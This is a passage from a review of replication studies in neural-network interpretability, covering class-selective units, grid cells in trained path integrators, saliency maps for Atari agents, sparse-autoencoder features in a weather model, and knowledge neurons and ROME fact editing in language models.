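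Leavitt and Morcos also argued that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes that networks don't need class selectivity and sometimes do worse with it. But they had mostly looked at whole training runs. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed selectivity over time and found that it matters for learning in the early epochs (the first passes through the training data). A selective unit can therefore help a network learn and still be dispensable once training is over.

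### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced points, which form a pattern of triangles, or equivalently hexagons, across the floor. Rats, mice and bats have such cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Grid cells come in groups called modules, whose cells share a spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires in one or a few spots.

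Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. In symbols, x(t) = x(0) + ∫v dt, where x is position and v is velocity.

To test the connection, researchers train a recurrent network on simulated walks around a square arena, typically 2.2 metres wide. The network receives the starting position and then the velocity at each step, and is trained to output the current position. The researchers then map each hidden unit's average activity across the arena and compute a grid score, which measures how well the map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. If grid-like units appear even though the training did not specify them, that suggests why evolution produced grid cells.

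Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, were the first to report grid-like units in trained neural networks. Later that year, a DeepMind-led study in *Nature* by Banino and colleagues claimed that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that Cueva and Wei's grids were square, unlike the brain's, and that the units in the *Nature* study scored no higher than smoothed random noise. Smoothness alone could therefore have produced the apparent grids in the *Nature* study.

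Sorscher and colleagues obtained much better grids by banning negative activations and changing the output that the networks learned to produce. Instead of coordinates, their networks had to produce the activity of simulated place cells, each with a peak at one location and a ring of inhibition around it. Networks of three different designs learned square grids with broad place cells and no ring, irregular patterns with the ring, and clean hexagonal grids with the ring and no negative activations.

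Their explanation, which they had first published in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), concerns the targets. Let *g* be the pattern of one unit's activity across the arena, and Σ the correlations between the target outputs at every pair of positions. In a simplified model, training changes the pattern according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg

where λ holds the activity in check. Any pattern is a sum of waves with different spacings, and the wave that Σ amplifies most comes to dominate. If the simulated place cells all have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, Σ amplifies each wave in proportion to its squared strength in that shape. For a plain bell-shaped (Gaussian) peak of width σ, a wave of frequency *k* has a squared strength of exp(−σ²k²). This is greatest at k = 0, where there is no wave at all. An inhibitory ring that exactly balances the peak removes the k = 0 component,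 so a real wave has to win. If the ring comes from subtracting a bell twice as wide, the winning waves are about 6.5σ apart, or 78 cm for a peak width of 12 cm. Banning negative activations then favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

Velocity does not appear in this equation. One of the three designs that learned hexagons in the *Neuron* article did not path integrate.

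### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns path integration also develops grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, random seed and target. The targets included plain coordinates, distance and angle, and simulated place cells of several shapes. A network counted as a successful path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8.

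Most networks learned to path integrate, but Schaeffer and colleagues found possible grid-like units in under 10% of these, even by that generous criterion. The percentage depends on which settings they tested, and they had concentrated on settings close to those that earlier researchers had used to get grids. The pattern across those settings is more informative. Networks trained to output coordinates never developed grids, nor did those trained on plain Gaussian place cells. Networks developed grids only when the training target had an inhibitory ring, and that target was almost always a difference of softmaxes.

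The sweep also revealed a reproducibility problem. The earlier papers described their targets as one Gaussian minus another of equal height, but the code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues followed the published description, they got no grids. They then searched the range of Gaussian targets for which the theory predicts grids, and only one of 1,086 runs beat the usual scores for the softmax target. Two more runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds did poorly.

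With the softmax target, they reproduced the main result. But nearly all these networks had only one module, and its spacing followed the target width the programmer had chosen, so the spacing could not count as a prediction about the brain. Real place cells vary in size and often fire in several spots. When the simulated place cells did the same, the networks still tracked position well, but the grids disappeared.

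Nayebi and colleagues reported in 2021 that trained networks predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, which seemed to support the networks as models of the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the better predictors had activity spread over more independent dimensions. Such activity gives a regression more independent signals to combine, which can improve its predictions whether or not the network resembles the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, but two other groups found the same relationship in studies of monkey vision and human hearing.

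### The reply from Sorscher's group

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) summarizes and answers its main points. Both groups had a model to defend, since Fiete had helped develop a leading hand-designed model of grid cells.

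According to that account, the reply treated the criticism as a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already explained when grids appear. This is a fair answer to the claim that the grids were an unexplained accident. In the theory, the targets do matter, and the summary of the *Neuron* article calls outputs with an inhibitory ring essential. But the article's highlights mention only path integration and non-negative firing. The reply doesn't support the broader claim that path integration alone produces grid cells, and the theory counts against it.

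The reply also maintained that plain Gaussian targets can produce grids, and included new code to show it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network with 50% dropout, and that it produced square grids. The grids disappeared when they reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or the training algorithm, although path integration remained good. They then trained the simpler networks on Gaussian targets of many widths, examined more than 177,000 units, and found no grids beyond what smoothed noise would produce. Xu and colleagues independently found that Gaussian targets needed an extra constraint to produce grids. The critics have the better evidence on this point, and square grids would be a poor match for the brain in any case.

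The dispute over sensitivity is less settled. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported that a target width of 12 cm works well but 11 and 13 cm do not. The reply showed grids across that range. The critics then enlarged their networks from 1,024 to 4,096 units to match the reply, and still found that grids appeared at some widths between 8 and 20 cm but not at others. The two groups reached opposite conclusions with closely related code, and someone else would have to rerun the experiments to find out why.

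Whether the brain could supply the necessary targets is a separate question. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. In other work from 2023, Schaeffer's group trained networks without place-cell targets, both to path integrate and to keep the codes for different positions well separated, and got several grid-cell modules.

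More recent theory also treats path integration as only part of the explanation for grid cells. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about the purpose of grid cells, finds that many models combining path integration with an efficient code for position produce realistic grids, but most produce only one module. Several modules appear only when the model also rewards a nonlinear code for position, which roughly means a code that keeps even similar places distinguishable.

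### Outcomes

The verdict on Cueva and Wei is the least certain of these, because the sweep covered only some of the possible training settings.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units detect objects (Zhou and colleagues, 2014) | Reinterpreted | The most activating images often share a theme, but the units tested miss most of the class or fire on much else |
| Class selectivity does not predict overall damage (Morcos and colleagues) | Held | Their critics found the same in other networks |
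| Selective units may therefore be unimportant or harmful (Morcos and colleagues) | Reinterpreted | The damage falls on a few classes, and the average hides it |
| Single units matter for particular classes (Zhou and colleagues, 2018) | Held with narrower scope | The effect recurs across seeds but is much weaker after dropout |
| Path integration produces square grids (Cueva and Wei) | Not recovered | Networks with coordinate outputs developed no grids in the sweep |
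| Path integration produces hexagonal grids (Banino and colleagues) | Reinterpreted | Similar patterns recur, but smoothed noise scores as well |
| Non-negative path integrators develop hexagonal grids (Sorscher and colleagues) | Held with narrower scope | The result recurs with particular place-cell targets |

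## Saliency maps for agents trained in simulators

The grid-cell networks learned to track a position in a simulated arena. Other networks, called agents, learn to act in a simulated world, such as a video game, by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn points more likely. People often explain an agent's choices with a saliency map of the screen. If the map highlights the ball in a tennis game, a viewer will readily conclude that the agent responds to the ball. Because the game runs on a computer, researchers can check this by moving the ball or removing it.

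### How to compute a map

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Perturbation methods make a larger change, such as painting over a patch of the screen, and compare the outputs before and after.

Suppose a screen has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that the agent's score for moving up is

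f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ = 1.5

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | Pixel 1 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0.6 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 |
| Turn the pixel black, take the size of the change in f | 0.6 | 0.9 | Pixel 2 |
| Replace the pixel with the average of the two (0.55), take the size of the change in f | 1.05 | 0.35 | Pixel 1 |

All of these results are correct. Pixel 1 has the larger weight, while pixel 2 is brighter and contributes more to the total. But someone who sees the map without knowing which change it measures can't tell what "important" means.

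In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, and software computes it by working backwards through the layers. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues preferred perturbation. They blurred one small patch at a time and took half the squared change in the agent's outputs as the patch's saliency. They chose blurring because it removes information while adding little, whereas a grey square might add a feature that the network responds to.

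### Stories told from maps

Greydanus and colleagues used these maps to explain agents that played Atari games better than people. Their agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the map marked little except the agent's paddle. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. In Space Invaders, they saw an agent pick out single aliens and aim at them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, they saw an agent switch into a "tunneling mode" to dig through the wall.

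The researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels to the screen that showed an expert agent's next move, and people without expertise could use the maps to spot agents that relied on these hints. This is decent evidence that a map can expose a cue the experimenters planted, but the researchers didn't check their explanations of aiming and tunnelling in this way.

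Few explanations based on saliency maps were tested by experiment. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019; presented at ICLR 2020) started from 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three came with an experiment. A single paper supplied 17 of the 46 claims, but tests were also uncommon when counted by paper, with the three tested claims coming from two of the 11.

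One of those tests is a good example to follow. The maps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent went past without eating it. By contrast, one paper reported that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, a claim that Atrey and colleagues consider unfalsifiable. A narrower version could be tested by replacing the diver with an enemy and checking whether the agent does the same thing.

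### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blurring a patch of the screen changes the image but not the underlying game state, and usually produces a screen that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead tested three hypotheses using Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object.

The first example came from Breakout, where the saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel in the bricks. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighted area should move with the tunnel. When researchers shifted the bricks left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them right, it became more salient. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. So the saliency depended on where the tunnel was. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, because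 the experiment tracked the map and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions changed the agent's reward, usually because it died early. The agent did depend on the score display, as the map suggested, but the map didn't show what the agent used the score for. The map also looked much the same whether the change did a little harm or a lot, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

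The third claim, also about Amidar, was that the agent watches for enemies close to it. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient on perturbation maps, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters changed the enemies' positions, the correlations weakened and varied in sign, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that changes along with distance probably produced the original pattern.

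Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore rather than explain, because the hypotheses they suggest still need to be tested by experiment. Two games and one type of agent provide little evidence for judging saliency maps in general, but the recommendation doesn't really depend on how often the maps mislead, since nobody can tell from a map alone whether it is misleading.

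A later study of Pong provided a clearer case. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose moves with a readable decision tree. They were surprised to find that the tree for Pong relied on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's program follows the ball, so the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%, and an agent can do well by tracking either one.

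They then turned to ordinary deep agents, whose maps marked the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would hope. When the opponent was made invisible but kept playing, these agents dropped to the level of random play. Because an invisible opponent might simply confuse an agent that has never seen such a screen, they also tested a version in which the opponent stayed visible but stood still after returning the ball. The agents did badly there too. Readable agents that could not use the opponent's position from the start learned to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, so the game can be played without that information.

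The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but it also marked everything else that moved, and viewers wrongly assumed that the agent used the ball as they would. This was not a replication of the original Pong story, because Greydanus's agent had a different design, with a memory, and its maps mostly left out the ball. These results don't show whether that agent also followed the opponent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to many games. The changes should make each game easier or leave it about as hard. One change, for example, stops all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. The study compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games. People did better on 13 of the altered games than on the originals, while the best of the standard agents lost more than half its performance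 on 10 of them. Such a drop shows that an agent relied on something the change removed, but identifying it requires further experiments like those on Pong.

### Randomising the network

A different kind of test keeps the input unchanged and removes what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and tried them on image classifiers.

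In the first test, they computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top down. After each replacement, they computed a new map and measured how similar it was to the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. A network trained this way can only guess the labels of new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

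Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results, which the two-pixel screen can explain. If the weights 3 and 1 are replaced with random ones, such as −1 and 2, the gradient map changes from (3, 1) to (−1, 2), and the other pixel becomes more important. Gradient × brightness changes from (0.6, 0.9) to (−0.2, 1.8). Ignoring signs, the brighter pixel still comes first, and a black pixel would score zero whatever the weights. A bird in the input image can therefore still be recognized in the map of a network with random weights.

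Critics soon questioned the test itself. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld objected to the pictures it used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so a good map should mark the digit for a trained network, and an untrained network may well respond to it too. Similar maps would then not show whether the method works. They designed tasks where the correct map was known and differed between the trained and untrained networks. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both objects for an untrained one.

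Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. One is that noise does very well. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different and pass, though they explain nothing. The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore the grass in a picture, no new top layer can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both times. On a test that covers parts of the picture and measures the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients.

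None of these critics dispute that a map should depend on the network it explains. The original result therefore held, but more narrowly. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a trained and a random network on standard picture collections, but not on other tasks. Yona and Greenfeld's point can fully account for the original failure, but Binder and colleagues' point about intact lower layers can't, since the maps stayed the same even with every layer randomised. The test is a poor way to rank methods because it gives noisy maps better scores. Researchers have since run other methods on random networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures for probes and sparse autoencoders.

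*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the test to game-playing agents. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when Huber's team randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a choice of action. The formula for these maps adds up changes in the outputs for all actions, including those the agent doesn't take. Counting only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

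They also started from a blank screen, uncovered the most salient pixels first and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. The results depended heavily on what filled the blank screen. When it was random noise, a random saliency map beat every method on two of the four games. Two methods did better after the researchers changed the perturbations these methods used, but they then did about as badly as a random map when the starting screen was black. Like the two-pixel table, these results suggest that a perturbation map mostly describes how the agent reacts to one particular way of altering the screen.

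### Features inside a weather model

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, simulates the atmosphere by predicting its state six hours ahead and repeating the step to forecast further. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's activations and found features that matched tropical cyclones and the daily and seasonal cycles. When they altered a cyclone feature, the predicted hurricane changed coherently and remained consistent with physical constraints.

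This is already better evidence than most of the Atari stories had, because an intervention showed that the feature can influence a forecast. It doesn't show whether GraphCast normally relies on that feature to predict cyclones, or whether a second autoencoder would find it. One could test GraphCast's reliance on the feature by weakening a storm in the starting data, checking whether the feature weakens too, and comparing the forecast with that of a conventional physics model given the same altered start.

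Follow-up work has only just begun. In April 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* reported that researchers had not yet applied such methods extensively to weather models. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) follows a cyclone feature through the storms of 2018 and 2019, including Hurricane Dorian, and makes some comparisons across five seeds. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) argues that features like these may depend on the model's architecture and the weather regime, which would make them unreliable as scientific variables. All of these studies appeared as preprints.

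### What a simulator can and cannot settle

A simulator lets an experimenter replay the same moment with one thing changed. Nobody can rerun a real junction with one pedestrian missing and every driver otherwise in the same state. In a game, this kind of change takes a few lines of code, and the screen still looks natural. The program also stores the exact position of every object, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the picture contains.

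The experiments can still give misleading results. Moving an enemy may also open an escape route, so the agent reacts to the route rather than the enemy. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work poorly on agents with memory, which retain information from earlier scenes. An edit may also create a scene that the agent would never reach by playing.

Applying the conclusions outside the simulator is harder. Atari games have few objects, simple graphics and often predictable opponents, and Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that results there may not transfer to more realistic settings. An experimenter can check every object in Pong, but can't list everything a car's camera might pick up on a wet road. A simulator can also create the shortcut that the agent learns. The Pong agents depended on an opponent that follows the ball almost perfectly, and they seemed excellent until somebody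 changed the opponent. A driving agent might likewise learn to follow the simulated traffic instead of the traffic lights, and tests in the same simulator would catch this only if somebody thought to make the other cars ignore the lights.

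## Knowledge neurons: are facts stored in identifiable places in a language model?

A language model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", but it has no list showing where each fact is stored. If researchers could find where a fact is stored, they could correct outdated facts or delete private information without retraining the whole network. Two influential studies reported finding such places.

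Both pointed to the feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, which alternate with the attention layers. A feed-forward layer processes each position in the text separately. It computes the activations of several thousand neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running result that later layers use. On one view, the layer acts as a memory in which each neuron responds to a pattern and adds the associated content.

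### A few neurons for each fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a paper presented at ACL in 2022, looked for the neurons behind 27,738 facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The version they used has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons, almost 37,000 in all. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ in 20 steps and added up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

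score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here P′ is the slope of P as the neuron's activation changes. If only that neuron changes, as in the formula, the score is exactly P(w̄) − P(0). A neuron scores 0.10 if switching it off would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.50 to 0.40.

Each relation, such as "capital of", had about nine wordings. For each wording, the researchers kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the highest. They then discarded neurons that recurred in too few of the wordings, since those might respond to grammar or to particular words. The threshold started at 70% of the wordings, and they adjusted it until the relation had between two and five neurons per fact on average.

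The method selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

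Some of this follows from the method. The small number of neurons depends on the adjustable threshold. Niu, Liu and colleagues found in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) that, with the threshold fixed at 70%, the average was 0.2 neurons for facts about people's native languages and 10.5 for facts about the instruments they play. The drop after suppression is also unsurprising, because the score measures how much the answer's probability falls without the neuron. A 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may still leave "Dublin" as the most likely answer.

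The editing experiment is more independent evidence. Dai and colleagues changed what about four neurons add to the running result, to favour a different answer. BERT then gave the new answer in 34% of cases, compared with none when random neurons were edited. So a handful of neurons can affect which answer BERT gives, though most of the edits failed.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied models that write from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that starts from a damaged input. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model GPT-J reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the experimenters add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the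 probability falls to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run, but restore the internal state at one token, in one layer or a few neighbouring ones, to its value from the first run. The effect of that state is

P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence.

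They tested this with an editing method called ROME. It treats the second step of a feed-forward layer as a table of weights W that turns a pattern k, such as "Space Needle", into content v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one computes new content v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the weights to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C summarises the other patterns the layer handles and is included so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Λ is chosen so that Ŵk\* equals v\*.

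When tested on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one nearly every time, and in 96% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, the true answer was more likely in 75% of cases, down from 78% before editing. An editing method based on knowledge neurons succeeded in 29% of cases, and the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22%. This tested whether the method generalised to another model, since Dai and colleagues had worked with BERT. ROME worked best at the middle layers and on the last token of the subject, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation of the tracing results.

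### Does the traced layer show where to edit?

That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer with a strong trace for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

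ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain and makes a correlation near zero weaker evidence. But the high success rate also shows that edits work almost equally well at many layers, including those where tracing finds little. Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and with measures that covered reworded prompts and neighbouring facts. The link was closest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise that tracing adds. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

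### A plural neuron and a new capital for Canada

Niu and colleagues tested whether the search for knowledge neurons finds anything specific to facts. They ran it on BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model has to choose between "those" and "that". The same neuron turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Switching it off made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is not plural but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together.

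The grammar neurons lay in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and suppressing them flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. This control counts against the idea that the method finds a special store of facts. Facts could still be stored there, because a model could handle facts and grammar in the same way, as Niu and colleagues suggest.

They also examined ROME's edits. After an edit meant to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

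| Share of tests passed after a ROME edit | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The edited statement itself | 96–100% | 100% |
| A synonym ("is a linguist" for "works in linguistics") | 52% | 58% |
| The reverse statement | 24–25% | 33–34% |

Edits usually survive a change in the words around the subject, but often fail when a key term changes or the sentence states the fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues had already reported that each direction needs a separate edit. But many people on LessWrong were still surprised to hear that ROME had limitations, which is partly why *But is it really in Rome*, a post there on tests with GPT-2 and GPT-J, was written.

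### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Suppose three middle layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle" when a model reads "Space Needle", and no other layer adds anything. If "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only options, a lead of 6 to 0 gives "Seattle" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. If someone then edits layer 3, which had contributed nothing, to add 10 points to "Paris", "Paris" leads by 10 to 6 and gets 98%. The edit has worked, but the three middle layers still add their 6 points to "Seattle". Anyone who took the edit's success as proof that layer 3 stored the fact would be wrong. Hase and colleagues suspect that ROME overrides information in this way.

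Tracing can also mislead, because restoring the state on the last token of "Space Needle" may only restore which building the sentence is about, while a later layer supplies the city. To check for this, Meng and colleagues restored a state while keeping the feed-forward layers at that token in their noisy condition, and found that states in the lowest layers lost their effect. This is good evidence that later feed-forward layers take part in recall, but it doesn't show that a particular fact is stored in a particular set of weights.

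To show that a fact is stored in one place, researchers would have to remove it there and find that the model could no longer recall it, however the question was worded, but still recalled other facts. The removal should also affect answers to questions that use the fact as a step, such as which state the Space Needle is in. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a network that comes close to meeting this standard because its designers gave it a separate memory. For each fact, one memory site carried 93–98% of the weight, and interfering with a different site did not impair recall. The network used the same site when the fact was the second step of a two-step question.

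### The defence

Meng and colleagues had conjectured from the start that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well, which would explain why edits work at many layers. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing may correctly show where a model carries information about a fact, and say that editing answers a different question. This is a reasonable defence of tracing, but if the two methods answer different questions, the success of ROME no longer confirms what tracing found.

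Others have proposed looser versions of the original claim. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that the claim is too rigid and neglects attention. They propose that which neurons are involved depends on the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them. *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, also by Chen, Cao and colleagues, reports that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact while also helping to store others. These versions fit the retests better, but they are harder to refute, because failing to find a fact in one place is weak evidence against them if the model may store it in several.

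### Newer tests

Causal tracing results depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the Space Needle's city at layer 18 for "is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to edit a single layer.

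Tracing looks better when results are averaged, at least in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that produce text by filling in masked words. Three ways of locating facts agreed closely in both models. In LLaDA, the layers they identified were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much broader range of layers.

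*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the knowledge-neuron method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were each among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 different prompts, which is hard to reconcile with each fact having its own neurons. Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. Under the original formula, switching off a single neuron with a positive score should lower that probability, so the rise presumably comes from how the neurons act together or how the ranking treats negative scores. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destinations, but leaves open whether this also applies to BERT. A November 2026 finding that fact recall is distributed but readable also fits poorly with the idea that a few neurons store each fact.

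The best recent case for single neurons concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. For 99% of 200 well-known names in the model Qwen2.5-7B, the top candidate was in the first six layers. When they misspelled "Barack Obama", the search usually found the same neuron. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12 and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Similar interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 names.

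They then replaced names with an "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. The correct answer was among the model's top five guesses for 63% of questions, compared with 2% when they activated a neuron for someone else. The test used questions that the model could answer when given the name, and the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention for each name, which inflates the result. Multiplying by −3 is also a stronger intervention than switching the neuron off, because it pushes the model away from Obama. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Even if the results are taken at face value, the neuron seems to give access to what the model knows about Obama, and finding it reveals little about where the model stores his wife's name.

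Engineers continue to use both older methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes locating a behaviour and then intervening on it as an established pipeline. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses causal tracing to choose seven neighbouring layers, although the paper concedes that these layers' weights "do not store facts in isolation". *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the knowledge-neuron score to find neurons related to social bias. Such methods can work without a correct theory of storage, as long as their developers directly measure the results of the edits.

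### Outcomes

The knowledge-neuron claim is *reinterpreted*. Repeating the search in BERT again finds small groups of influential neurons, but it also finds them for grammar, and a neuron's influence over an answer is not evidence that it stores the fact. Causal tracing has *held with narrower scope*. The role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token appears in averages, but the layer for a single fact can change with the wording. The idea that a fact is best edited at its traced layer was *not recovered* when Hase and colleagues tested it fact by fact.

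## Algorithms recovered from small networks: modular addition, group multiplication and induction heads

Small networks trained on a mathematical task are easier to check than language models, because the task has an exact definition and an experimenter can often try every possible input. By contrast, nobody knows in advance how a language model ought to recall that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Researchers have claimed to recover whole algorithms from these small networks, and several groups have rerun the best-known results.

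### Addition on a circle

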